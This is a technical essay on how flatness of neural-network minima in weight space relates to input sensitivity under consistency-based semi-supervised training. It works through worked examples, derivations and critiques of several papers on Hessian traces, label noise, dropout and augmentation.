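Since $v$ and $-v$ are equally likely, the odd terms average to zero. The squares of the $p$ entries of $v$ sum to 1, so each averages $1/p$, and products of different entries average to zero. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_v[L(w + sv)] - L(w) = \frac{s^2}{2p}\, \text{tr}\, H + O(s^4)$$

*How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) calls this rise the average-direction sharpness. At interpolation, it equals $\tfrac{s^2}{2p}\|J_w\|_F^2$ for the halved loss and $\tfrac{s^2}{p}\|J_w\|_F^2$ for the unhalved loss.

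Dividing by $p$ makes the average rise along random rays insensitive to a single sharp direction. Suppose a network has a million weights and one direction with curvature 1,000. A step of length 1 in that direction raises the loss by 500, but the direction adds only 0.0005 to the average rise for steps of length 1 along random rays. Gaussian noise offsets the division by $p$ because its steps are longer, with $\epsilon z$ having length close to $\epsilon\sqrt p$. In the same network, noise with standard deviation 0.01 on each weight moves the weights a distance of about 10.

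### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example is $f = abx$ with one training example, $x = y = 1$, and the loss $\tfrac12(ab - 1)^2$. Its weight Jacobian is $(b, a)$, and its Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix} + (ab - 1)\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The residual term has zeros on its diagonal, so the Hessian's trace is $a^2 + b^2$ everywhere. Every point with $ab = 1$ is a minimum where the network computes $f = x$, but the trace is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and 100.01 at $(10, 0.1)$.

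Multiplying out $(a + \epsilon z_1)(b + \epsilon z_2)$ gives the average consistency loss exactly as $\epsilon^2(a^2 + b^2) + \epsilon^4$. Among the minima of the training loss, it is smallest at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. If we add it to the training loss with weight $\lambda$, the optimum has $a = b$ and $ab = 1 - 2\lambda\epsilon^2$, which is 0.98 for $\lambda = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. Adding this term therefore leads to the balanced solution and, apart from the slight shrinkage, leaves the function unchanged. The minimum at $(1, 1)$ is 50 times flatter than the one at $(10, 0.1)$, but both give the same predictions on new data. This is why rescaling is a standard objection to flatness measures.

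The input Jacobian is $ab = 1$ at both points, so low sensitivity to inputs does not imply low sensitivity to weights. Cicek and Soatto (2018), in *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning*, found something similar in real networks. They used virtual adversarial training to train three networks, with 1,000, 2,500 and 10,000 units per hidden layer, on a two-dimensional toy dataset. The three networks had the same decision boundary and almost identical outputs, but when Cicek and Soatto moved the weights up the gradient of the loss, the larger networks took more steps to fail.

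In bigger models, weight noise can also change the function. In *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022) derived the penalty for a linear network with two weight matrices, whose function depends only on their product $M = W_2 W_1$. Once the noise has balanced the two factors, the remaining penalty is proportional to the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of $M$ applied to the training inputs. In the two-weight example, this is $2|ab|$, which is the same at every minimum. When many matrices $M$ fit the data, however, the penalty favours those of low rank. So the flattening comes partly from rebalancing, which cannot help on new data, and partly from a preference for simpler functions, which might help.

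### Away from interpolation

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, bound the residual term by the training loss. For one output and squared loss, the residual term's largest eigenvalue in absolute value is at most $\rho_f\sqrt{2L}$, where $\rho_f$ bounds the curvature of the output in the weights. (The paper prints $\rho_f$ inside the square root, which scales wrongly when both $f$ and $y$ are doubled.) The two-weight example attains the bound with $\rho_f = 1$. But the bound falls only as the square root of the loss, and the trace sums $p$ eigenvalues, so in a network with millions of weights a small loss alone does not guarantee a small residual trace.

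A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the raw scores of a plain ReLU network are piecewise linear in each single weight. The diagonal of the residual term is therefore zero, and the trace comes from the Gauss-Newton term alone, as in the two-weight example. Orvieto and colleagues use this to show that, for such models, small weight noise on the ordinary training loss acts as a pure Gauss-Newton penalty. The result no longer holds exactly if the network includes a softmax or batch normalisation (which rescales each unit's inputs using statistics of the batch), because these make the outputs curved in each weight.

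Even in a plain ReLU network, a second derivative of zero can be misleading, because it leaves out an infinitely narrow spike at the kink where a unit switches on. Noise of any size switches some unit on or off for a few images. The share of such images is proportional to $\epsilon$, and so is the average change in output for each of them. Over a large dataset, the labelled loss can therefore gain a term of order $\epsilon^2$, the same order as the trace term. The consistency loss squares the change before averaging, so the kinks contribute to it only at order $\epsilon^3$.

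Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, tested whether the residual term matters in practice. They call it the nonlinear modelling error. On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, they trained image classifiers with three penalties:

- Gaussian weight noise on the labelled loss, which adds $\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\text{tr}\, H$ to second order (their formula omits the $\tfrac12$)
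- the Hessian trace itself, estimated with random vectors
- the trace of the Gauss-Newton term alone.

The Gauss-Newton penalty improved accuracy on ImageNet by 1.6 per cent, while the other two gave little improvement. Dauphin and colleagues conclude that penalising the residual term is harmful, because that term holds information about which units would be useful to switch on or off. They also estimated the two traces by different methods, so some of the gap could come from the noisier estimate of the full trace, though using two random vectors instead of one made no difference.

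Their other experiments show that the residual term affects training even when it isn't penalised. Penalising the gradient norm makes each update depend on the Hessian. Without this penalty, networks with ReLU units and networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, both reached 76.8 per cent on ImageNet. The penalty improved the GELU networks and made the ReLU networks worse. Giving ReLU an artificial second derivative nearly closed the gap, and removing GELU's second derivative cancelled its advantage. SAM worked with both kinds of unit because it actually moves the weights, which captures the effect of nearby kinks. Consistency training with weight noise also compares two separate settings of the weights, so it probably works with both kinds too.

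The result is mostly encouraging for consistency training, because the consistency loss penalises $\|J_w\|_F^2$ but not the residual term, and so resembles the penalty that worked. But this also weakens the claim about flatness. The residual term is part of the Hessian trace, so when training reduces $\|J_w\|_F^2$, the whole trace can fall by less, or even rise.

### Cross-entropy

Let $S$ be the Jacobian of the raw scores with respect to the weights. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is $f - y$, where $f$ holds the predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The matrix of second derivatives with respect to the scores is $A = \text{diag}(f) - f f^\top$, which does not depend on the label. The Gauss-Newton term is therefore $S^\top A S$.

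This equals the Fisher matrix, $F = J_w^\top \text{diag}(1/f)\, J_w$. Substituting the Jacobian of the probabilities, $J_w = AS$, gives $F = S^\top A\, \text{diag}(1/f)\, A\, S$. The middle three factors multiply to $A$ because $A\,\text{diag}(1/f) = I - f\mathbf{1}^\top$ and the columns of $A$ sum to zero, so $F = S^\top A S$.

The Fisher matrix is the average Hessian when labels are drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. The errors $f_i - y_i$ then average to zero, so the residual term vanishes whatever the weights, even if the network fits its data badly. A KL consistency loss also uses the network's own predictions as soft labels. With small weight noise, its average is $\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\text{tr}\, F$, which is, up to a constant, the penalty that did best for Dauphin and colleagues. They estimated it by drawing a label from the model and squaring the length of the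 resulting gradient, which also needs no true label.

The squared consistency loss that Athiwaratkun and colleagues used gives $\epsilon^2\,\text{tr}(S^\top A^2 S)$ instead. With two classes and a predicted probability $q$, $A^2 = 2q(1-q)A$, so the squared penalty falls faster than the KL penalty as the network becomes more confident. The same is true with input noise.

Athiwaratkun and colleagues expect their argument for squared loss to carry over to cross-entropy, but this is doubtful for the residual term. As a two-class network becomes confident, its error $1-q$ shrinks together with the entries of $A$, which have size $q(1-q)$. At 99 per cent confidence, the error is 0.0100 and the entries have size 0.0099. A near-zero training loss therefore makes both parts of the Hessian small, but it does not make the residual term negligible beside the Gauss-Newton term.

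### Which images the average covers

The consistency loss averages over labelled and unlabelled images, whereas the Hessian of the training loss involves only the labelled ones. The 2018 experiments on CIFAR-10 used 4,000 labelled and 46,000 unlabelled images, but each batch of 100 contained 50 labelled images, so they made up half of the average. Since $\|J_w\|_F^2$ cannot be negative, its mean over the labelled images was at most twice the average that training penalised. If the batches had sampled all images equally, labelled images would have made up only 8 per cent of the average, and their mean could have been up to 12.5 times as large as the penalised average.

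Athiwaratkun and colleagues avoid the mismatch by writing the random-ray formula for the population loss, for which the unlabelled images are a good sample. But the network still makes errors on new images, so the residual term in the Hessian of the population loss is not zero. That term can vanish for the training loss, but then the average covers the wrong images. If all the images come from one source, this mismatch is probably mild, unless the network has become much more confident on the images whose labels it has seen.

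### Dropout and large noise

The weight noise in those experiments came from dropout, and is neither small nor Gaussian. Dropout sets each activation $h_j$ in a layer to zero with probability $q$ and otherwise multiplies it by $1/(1-q)$. The 13-layer network used $q = 0.5$, so each activation in the affected layers was either zeroed or doubled.

Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, expanded the training loss in this kind of noise. The same expansion of a squared consistency loss, with a clean teacher and dropout in one layer, gives

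$$\frac{q}{1-q} \sum_j h_j^2 \left\| \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j} \right\|^2$$

Seen as weight noise, dropout multiplies all the outgoing weights of a unit by the same random factor, so large weights get large noise.

This removes the preference for balanced weights. In the two-weight network, dropout on the hidden value $ax$ with $q = 0.5$ turns the output into 0 or 2, so the squared change is 1 at both $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$. In any ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged under every dropout mask, but it can greatly change the Hessian trace. Dropout consistency therefore cannot by itself force the trace to be small.

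It can still select among functions and among ways of computing them. If two hidden units both contribute to the output, so that $a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 = 1$, dropout favours an equal split because it penalises $(a_1b_1)^2 + (a_2b_2)^2$. Once each unit is balanced, Gaussian noise penalises $2(|a_1b_1| + |a_2b_2|)$, which is the same for any split into positive parts.

The size of the noise may be less of a problem than its shape. Wei and colleagues replaced dropout in language models with penalties and gradient noise derived from second-order expansions, and matched its performance. They also found that averaging the loss over several dropout masks per step made the models worse on held-out text, even though the expected training loss was the same. Adding the lost noise back to the gradients restored their performance. So some of dropout's benefit comes from randomness in the updates, which no formula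 for the average penalty captures.

Gaussian noise can also be too large. In the two-weight network, the $\epsilon^4$ term comes from the product of the two perturbations. Orvieto and colleagues show that in a two-layer linear network the corresponding term grows in proportion to width, while the useful $\epsilon^2$ term stays bounded. In the linear case this term does not depend on the weights, so the harm comes from noise in the individual updates. Perturbing one randomly chosen layer per step, with larger noise to compensate, avoids the problem. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy by 0.3 points from a baseline of 94.4 per cent, whereas noise on all layers at once helped only if it was very small.

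### Trace and largest eigenvalue

Near a minimum, the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ exceeds the loss at the centre by about $\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\kappa_{\max}$, where $\kappa_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. SAM aims to reduce this excess, whereas random weight noise reduces the trace, and the two penalties can rank minima differently. Suppose the Hessian has one nonzero eigenvalue, equal to 10, at one minimum and 100 nonzero eigenvalues, all equal to 1, at another. The weight-noise penalty is lower at the first, where the trace is 10 rather than 100, but the worst-case penalty is lower at the second, where $\kappa_{\max}$ is 1 rather than 10. A small trace at a minimum guarantees a small $\kappa_{\max}$, because no eigenvalue there is negative, but the trace can be large even when $\kappa_{\max}$ is small.

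Wen and colleagues prove that, for small steps near a connected set of minima, SAM minimises $\kappa_{\max}$ when each batch contains the full dataset, and the trace of the Hessian when each batch contains one example. The second result is easy to see for a network with one output. At interpolation, the Hessian of the loss on a single example is the outer product of a gradient vector with itself, so its only non-zero eigenvalue equals its trace. Reducing the largest eigenvalue for each example therefore reduces the average trace. The theorems do not cover the intermediate batch sizes that people use in practice.

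Cicek and Soatto proposed a worst-case version for semi-supervised learning, in which the consistency loss is computed under the most damaging small change to the weights. Their algorithm only approximates this. On each batch, it takes a small step up the loss along a random half of the weights, then an ordinary step down along the other half. It uses the cross-entropy and the uncertainty of predictions for unlabelled images instead of a consistency loss. It took more uphill steps to raise the loss sharply in the resulting networks than in ordinarily trained ones.

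### Noise on the labels

Label noise can penalise $\|J_w\|_F^2$ during training without a consistency loss or explicit weight noise. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied stochastic gradient descent on a squared loss with fresh noise added to the label at every step. They proved that a solution with zero training error attracts this process only if it is a local minimum, among such solutions, of the squared length of the output's gradient in the weights, $\|J_w\|_F^2$, averaged over the labelled examples.

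The two-weight network shows the mechanism. Let $r$ be the error at some step, label noise included, and $\eta$ the learning rate. The update takes $a$ to $a - \eta r b$ and $b$ to $b - \eta r a$, so

$$a_{\text{new}}^2 - b_{\text{new}}^2 = (a^2 - b^2)(1 - \eta^2 r^2)$$

Without label noise, $r$ goes to zero once $ab = 1$ and the imbalance stops changing, whereas label noise keeps $r$ fluctuating and the imbalance shrinking. Starting from $(10, 0)$ with $\eta = 0.01$ and label noise of $\pm 1$, $ab$ goes from 0 to fluctuating around 1 within a step or two, but the imbalance takes roughly 3,500 to 7,000 steps to halve. Blanc and colleagues describe the same two phases in general, with a fast fall in the error followed by slow movement among the solutions that fit.

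In their examples, this slow phase improved the function. On a dataset of 12 points on a line, small ReLU networks trained without label noise fitted the points with a different curve from each random start. With label noise, they settled on simple curves that bend no more than needed to fit the points.

Damian and colleagues extended the theory to larger learning rates and showed that the process approaches a stationary point of a regularised loss. For small $\eta$, the added term is

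$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4B}\, \text{tr}\, H$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise and $B$ the batch size. Gaussian weight noise of variance $\eta\sigma^2/(2B)$ on the training loss would add the same amount. In effect, the label noise makes the weights jitter and the jitter supplies the penalty. At larger learning rates the penalty falls more heavily on large eigenvalues. For an eigenvalue at 95 per cent of the limit $2/\eta$, beyond which gradient descent becomes unstable, it is about three times what the trace formula gives. As the largest eigenvalue approaches that limit it dominates the penalty, which then resembles that of full-batch SAM.

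To test this, Damian and colleagues started an 18-layer network at two solutions that fitted all of CIFAR-10's training labels but generalised poorly. One came from full-batch gradient descent and had a test accuracy of 76 per cent. The other came from first memorising random labels and had a test accuracy of 48 per cent. They then trained from each solution with 20 per cent of the labels randomly flipped at each step. The first reached the test accuracy of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and the second came within one percentage point of it. The Hessian trace fell as accuracy rose, but the experiment does not show that the lower trace caused the improvement, because both changed during training and label flipping also stops the network from becoming fully confident.

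## How flatness in the weights limits sensitivity to the inputs

Weight noise does not penalise the input Jacobian directly, but the two Jacobians are linked because a network's first layer multiplies the input by weights. Shifting the input therefore has the same effect as some change to the first layer. Borovykh, Oosterlee and Bohté (2019), in *Generalization in fully-connected neural networks for time series forecasting*, wrote this change down. If $W_1$ is the matrix of first-layer weights and $e$ is a shift of the input,

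$$W_1(x + e) = (W_1 + E)\,x, \qquad E = \frac{W_1 e\, x^\top}{\|x\|^2}$$

The later layers receive the same numbers either way, so the output is the same however large the shift. The size of $E$ is $\|W_1 e\|/\|x\|$. A network that tolerates small changes in $W_1$ therefore tolerates small changes in $x$ too, unless $W_1$ is large or $x$ is small.

### The first-layer inequality

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, turned this link into a bound on derivatives. Take a network with one output, and let $u$ hold the derivatives of that output with respect to the entries of $W_1 x$. The chain rule gives

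$$\nabla_{W_1} f = u\,x^\top, \qquad \nabla_x f = W_1^\top u$$

The norm of the weight gradient is $\|u\|\|x\|$. The norm of the input gradient is at most $\|W_1\|\|u\|$, where $\|W_1\|$ is the largest singular value of $W_1$, the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Eliminating $\|u\|$ leaves

$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1} f\|$$

This holds for any weights and any non-zero input, and it involves no labels. At interpolation, the trace of the Hessian of the halved squared loss equals the average of $\|\nabla_w f\|^2$ over the training examples. The first-layer weights contribute only part of that average, so

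$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2 \le \frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i \|x_i\|^2}\; \text{tr}\, H$$

The argument holds only if every entry of $W_1$ is a separate weight, so it does not cover convolutional networks, although Ma and Ying say it does. A convolution uses the same weights at many positions, and the contributions from those positions to the gradient can cancel. Suppose a convolution with a single weight $w$ multiplies each pixel of a two-pixel image, and a second layer combines the results, so that $f = v_1 w x_1 + v_2 w x_2$. With $w = 1$, $v = (1, -1)$, the image $(1, 1)$ and a target of 0, the network fits its one example exactly. The derivative with respect to $w$ is $1 - 1 = 0$. The Hessian trace is 2, and the inequality would limit the squared input gradient to 1, but it is actually 2. The evidence for convolutional networks is therefore experimental.

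### One function, two bounds

The two-weight network $f = abx$, again with the single example $x = y = 1$, shows how much the bound depends on $\|W_1\|$. With $b$ as the first layer, the bound on the squared input gradient is $b^2(a^2 + b^2)$, which equals $1 + b^4$ wherever $ab = 1$.

| $(a, b)$ | Hessian trace | Bound | Squared input gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(1, 1)$ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
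| $(10, 0.1)$ | 100.01 | 1.0001 | 1 |
| $(0.1, 10)$ | 100.01 | 10,001 | 1 |

The two sharp minima have the same trace and compute the same function, but their bounds differ by a factor of about 10,000. The bound is also tighter at $(10, 0.1)$ than at the flat minimum. So the trace alone is not enough to rank networks by sensitivity.

In this network, a small trace still guarantees low sensitivity, since $|ab| \le (a^2 + b^2)/2$, but this guarantee fails with two inputs. Take $f = a(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$ with $a = 1$ and $b = (1, 100)$, and a single training example $x = (1, 0)$ with target 1. The trace is only 2, because changing $b_2$ has no effect on an example whose second input is zero, but the squared norm of the input gradient is 10,001. The bound therefore needs the factor $\|W_1\|^2$ to account for sensitivity in directions where the training data have no component.

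Ma and Ying argue that $\|W_1\|$ stays moderate in practice. Gradient descent with a small learning rate nearly preserves the imbalance between neighbouring layers of a ReLU network ($a^2 - b^2$ in the two-weight case), so training that starts with balanced layers is unlikely to end at a point like $(0.1, 10)$. In their fully connected network, $\|W_1\|$ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over the first 20,000 steps and was only 2.27 at step 50,000. Even so, the factor $\|W_1\|^2$ in the bound grew almost fivefold.

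They also compared the two gradients directly, using the root mean square of each over the training data. They trained the fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, and VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate at a batch size of 20, and the batch size at a learning rate of 0.1. Their scatter plots show a strong correlation between the two gradients in both networks, and larger learning rates and smaller batches tended to make both gradients smaller. This fits the inequality but doesn't show that flatter weights caused the lower sensitivity, since the training settings could have affected each gradient separately.

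### Where stochastic gradient descent can settle

Learning rate and batch size matter because they determine which minima are stable. Near an interpolating solution, let $d$ be the distance of the current weights from the solution, as a vector, and let $g_i = \nabla_w f(x_i)$. To first order, a step with learning rate $\eta$ on a batch of $B$ examples changes $d$ to

$$d_{\text{new}} = (I - \eta A)\, d, \qquad A = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} g_i g_i^\top$$

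A solution is linearly stable if repeated steps of this kind do not make the deviation grow on average. Ma and Ying define stability of order $k$ by the average of $k$-fold products of the entries of $d$. They prove that it limits each weight's gradients:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_{ij}^{2k} \le \frac{2^k B^{k-1}}{\eta^k} \quad \text{for every weight } j$$

With $k = 1$, adding this up over all $p$ weights gives $\text{tr}\,H \le 2p/\eta$, which is very weak for a large network.

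Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, proves a much better bound, $2B/\eta$, for a version of the trace that ignores rescaling. The proof never uses that feature, so it works for the ordinary trace too. Suppose that the average squared length of $d$ does not grow in one step, whatever the direction of $d$. Summing this condition over a full set of perpendicular directions gives

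$$2\eta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{tr}\, A] \ge \eta^2\, \mathbb{E}[\text{tr}\, A^2]$$

The average of $\text{tr}\, A$ is $\text{tr}\, H$. The average of $\text{tr}\, A^2$ is at least $(\text{tr}\, H)^2/B$, because $\text{tr}\, A^2$ is at least the sum of $\|g_i\|^4/B^2$ over the batch, and the mean of a square is never less than the square of the mean. Therefore

$$\text{tr}\, H \le \frac{2B}{\eta}$$

For a million weights, a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.1, this limit is 400, whereas summing over the weights gives a limit of 20 million. The limit is exact in the two-weight network with its single example. At $\eta = 0.1$ the trace cannot exceed 20, so training can settle at $(1, 1)$ but not at either of the sharp minima. At $\eta = 0.01$ the limit is 200, and all three minima are stable.

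Miyagawa checked the theorem on a two-layer ReLU network with 10 hidden units and 25 training examples, for 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The stability condition, which the theorem assumes, held for 11 of them, and all 11 met the bound, as they must if the theorem is correct. The more informative result is that the condition failed for the other 16.

### From low sensitivity to a bound on the error

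Ma and Ying go on to bound the error on new data. Up to constants that include $\|W_1\|^2$, the learning rate and the batch size, their bound is

$$\text{error} \lesssim n^{1/k}\delta^2 + \varepsilon M^2$$

The idea is that a network that is right at a training example and changes slowly around it must be nearly right close by. The assumptions are strong:

- The network fits every training example exactly, the labels contain no noise, and the solution is stable to order $k$.
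- All but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs lie within a distance $\delta$ of some training example.
- The outputs of the network and of the true function never exceed $M$ in size, and the true function has bounded slope.
- The weight gradient does not grow sharply when the weights move a little.

The factor $n^{1/k}$ appears because stability limits an average over the training examples, whereas the proof needs a limit for the worst one.

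Coverage of the data is the hardest of these assumptions to meet. If the inputs fill an $s$-dimensional manifold, $\delta$ shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/s}$, so the first term goes to zero only when $s < 2k$. (Ma and Ying give the stricter condition $s < k$.) If images varied in 30 independent ways, halving $\delta$ would take about a billion ($2^{30}$) times as many images. The theorem therefore probably explains little about how networks generalise on natural images.

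### Using every layer

The first-layer bound can be misleading when we compare different networks. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, trained 100 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, varying the learning rate, batch size and random initialisation. In some combinations, networks with a larger bound had lower sensitivity. Sensitivity still rose with the Hessian trace, so differences in the factor $\|W_1\|/\|x\|$ must have reversed the correlation between the bound and sensitivity.

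Chen and colleagues therefore use all the linear layers. They extend the inequality to several outputs by replacing the gradients with Jacobians, then apply it to the input $x^l$ of each layer $l$, and add up the results:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,l} \left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i^l}\right\| \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,l} \frac{\|W_l\|^2}{\|x_i^l\|^2}}\; \sqrt{\text{tr}\, H}$$

The two sides correlated positively in all of Chen and colleagues' settings. But the left side now depends on the weights as well as the function they compute. In the two-weight network it is 11 at $(10, 0.1)$ and 1.1 at $(0.1, 10)$, although both settings give the same function, so some of the correlation may come from weight scales that affect both sides. Chen and colleagues also include convolutional layers, but the two-pixel convolution violates this bound too, with 2.83 on the left side and 1.73 on the right.

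They then tested 181 pretrained vision transformers, image classifiers that process a picture as a sequence of patches. They scaled sensitivity by the size of the input and sharpness by the sizes of the weights. Most models followed the expected positive relation, but two families, MobileViT and FastViT, were clear outliers. Without the scaling there was no correlation, which is further evidence that the raw trace is a poor way to compare networks with different weight scales.

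In *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) define geometric complexity as the average of $\|J_x\|_F^2$ over the training inputs. Consistency training with small Gaussian input noise penalises this quantity directly, and the first-layer inequality bounds it for flat solutions. Dherin and colleagues argue that many common techniques keep geometric complexity low, including weight decay, added noise and penalties on sharpness.

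The layers can also be combined in a way that keeps the input gradient itself on the left. Let $h_l$ be the input to layer $l$, and $J_{h_l}$ its Jacobian with respect to $x$. Repeating the first-layer argument at each layer, squaring and adding gives

$$\|\nabla_x f\|^2 \sum_l \frac{\|h_l\|^2}{\|W_l\|^2 \|J_{h_l}\|^2} \le \|\nabla_w f\|^2$$

In the two-weight network the sum is $1/a^2 + 1/b^2$, so the bound on the squared input gradient is $(a^2 + b^2)/(1/a^2 + 1/b^2) = a^2b^2$. This bound is exact at every minimum, however unbalanced the weights, but computing it requires the size of every layer's weights as well as the trace.

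### Removing the symmetries

Miyagawa deals with rescaling by treating all the weight settings that it connects as a single point, and taking the Hessian trace over the space of such points. In the two-weight network only the product $m = ab$ remains, so $(10, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 10)$ become the same point. Call the new quantity the quotient trace. For squared loss at interpolation, Miyagawa proves that

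$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2 \le \frac{\Lambda^2 C^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2} \times \text{quotient trace}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the norm of the first layer in one chosen representative of the point. The theorem assumes that some constant $C$ limits how much larger the first-layer gradient can be than the gradient in the reduced space. In the two-weight network, the bound equals the true value, 1, at the solution.

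The quotient trace depends on how we measure distance in the reduced space, so removing the symmetry is not enough to measure sensitivity. Miyagawa allows any fixed choice of distance. If distance is the change in $m$, the function $mx$ is linear in $m$, so its quotient trace at $x = 1$ is 1 for every $m$, even though the squared input gradient is $m^2$. The constants $\Lambda$ and $C$ then contain all the information about sensitivity. If distance is instead the relative change in $m$, the quotient trace is $m^2$, which equals the squared input gradient. The theorem holds in both cases, but in this example a low quotient trace implies a small input gradient only in the second.

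Miyagawa also derives an error bound, assuming that the network is exactly affine near each training example. In the experiment, all 28 networks that interpolated the training data satisfied the bound, but the test points were chosen to lie within 0.15 of the training points. The cross-entropy case remains open because the residual term does not vanish.

### From inputs back to weights

A minimum can be sharp even if the function has zero sensitivity to its inputs. If the target in the two-weight network is 0, the point $(a, b) = (0, 100)$ is a minimum. The network outputs 0 for every input there, so the input gradient is zero, but the Hessian trace is 10,000.

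Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, nevertheless argue that suitable data augmentation leads to flatter minima. They require the augmentation to have positive probability density everywhere within some radius $\gamma$ of each image. A small change $\Delta$ in the weights changes the output by $J_w \Delta$. If the rows of $J_x$ are independent, some input change $\delta$ satisfies $J_x \delta = J_w \Delta$ and so has the same effect. A network with zero loss throughout the ball of inputs should then also have zero loss for all weight changes up to size

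$$\gamma\; \min_x \frac{\sigma_{\min}(J_x)}{\sigma_{\max}(J_w)}$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest singular values.

This argument gives no useful guarantee for squared loss. If the loss is zero throughout the ball, the output is constant there, so $J_x = 0$ and the guaranteed radius is zero. The argument might work for a loss that is exactly zero over a range of outputs, such as the count of misclassified images. But even with the singular values Yoo and Yoon measured on CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset similar to CIFAR-10, the guaranteed radius in the weights is only about 0.004 times the radius in the inputs. The proof also relies on a linear approximation and compares the sharpest solutions that exist with and without augmentation, rather than the ones training finds.

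The CIFAR-100 experiments used five augmentations and three measures of sharpness, where lower means flatter. The noise measure is the inverse of the largest Gaussian weight noise that leaves the loss almost unchanged. The smoothed loss is the average loss under a fixed amount of weight noise, and the worst-case measure uses the small weight change that increases the loss most. The table also gives the percentage of augmented images within a distance of 0.5 of the original.

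| Augmentation | Within 0.5 (%) | Noise measure | Smoothed loss | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 179.9 | 2.37 | 8.98 |
| AugMix | 9.93 | 155.7 | 1.87 | 8.35 |
| RandAugment | 3.78 | 151.2 | 1.67 | 7.95 |
| PixMix | 0.12 | 136.1 | 1.40 | 8.00 |
| DeepAugment | 0.01 | 71.6 | 2.38 | 13.49 |
| StyleAug | 0.00 | 135.5 | 3.39 | 42.82 |

DeepAugment and StyleAug, which use neural networks to alter the image, produced almost no images near the originals and failed to flatten the minimum on two of the three measures. Yoo and Yoon take this as support for their condition. But on the noise measure both gave flatter minima than no augmentation, and DeepAugment gave the flattest of all. DeepAugment also reduced accuracy on ordinary test images from 65 per cent to 49 per cent, and StyleAug reduced it to 39 per cent. Because the smoothed loss includes the loss at the unperturbed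 weights, their poor scores on the smoothed loss may partly reflect a poor fit. On ImageNet, StyleAug gave a clearly sharper minimum on all three measures.

It is also doubtful that the successful augmentations meet the condition. For PixMix, 0.11 per cent of images lay within 0.01 of the original and 0.12 per cent within 0.5, so nearly all the images within 0.5 were almost unchanged. PixMix still had the lowest smoothed loss. We cannot tell from distances alone whether the samples fill a ball in 3,072 dimensions, and the shifts and flips of ordinary consistency training certainly do not fill one. Gaussian pixel noise meets the condition, but the problem with squared loss remains.

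### What the implication covers

For consistency training, there is better support for the claim that flatness in the weights limits sensitivity to the inputs than for the converse, and the argument does not need the Hessian. Small Gaussian weight noise penalises $\|J_w\|_F^2$ at both labelled and unlabelled images. The first-layer inequality holds at each image separately, so the penalty also limits $J_x$ at these images, including misclassified ones, as long as $\|W_1\|$ stays moderate.

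The Hessian version is narrower because it applies only at the training examples of a network that fits them exactly under squared loss. Ma and Ying extend it to a small ball around each example by assuming that the weight gradient stays bounded nearby. Both versions require unshared first-layer weights, which convolutional networks lack. In the other direction, the example at $(0, 100)$ shows that low input sensitivity does not guarantee a small Hessian trace, so any theorem linking the two this way must also restrict the scale of the weights.

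## What was measured in networks trained for consistency

The derivations cover small Gaussian noise, while real consistency training uses shifts, flips and dropout. *Improving Consistency-Based Semi-Supervised Learning with Weight Averaging* (Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues, 2018) examined how these methods affect a network's weights. It was the first version of *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data*, and the account of flatness changed between the two versions.

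### The 2018 training runs

They trained the 13-layer network on CIFAR-10 in three ways, each for 180 epochs (passes through the data). The Π model and Mean Teacher used 4,000 labelled and 46,000 unlabelled images, while the supervised network used only the cross-entropy on the 4,000 labelled ones. The weight $\lambda$ on the consistency loss rose from 0 to 100 over the first five epochs. Mean Teacher used $\alpha = 0.97$, so it averaged over only about 33 steps. In the Π model, gradients passed only through the student. This is harmless here because each branch had its own random perturbations.

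The learning rate started at 0.1 and followed a cosine curve that would have reached zero at epoch 210. At epoch 180 it was still 0.005, so the weights of all three networks were still changing when the measurements ended.

The consistency-trained networks moved much more. The gradient of the consistency loss stayed large until the end of training, and it was much larger than both the cross-entropy gradient and the gradient in supervised training. Athiwaratkun and colleagues concluded that stochastic gradient descent keeps exploring many solutions under consistency training instead of settling on one.

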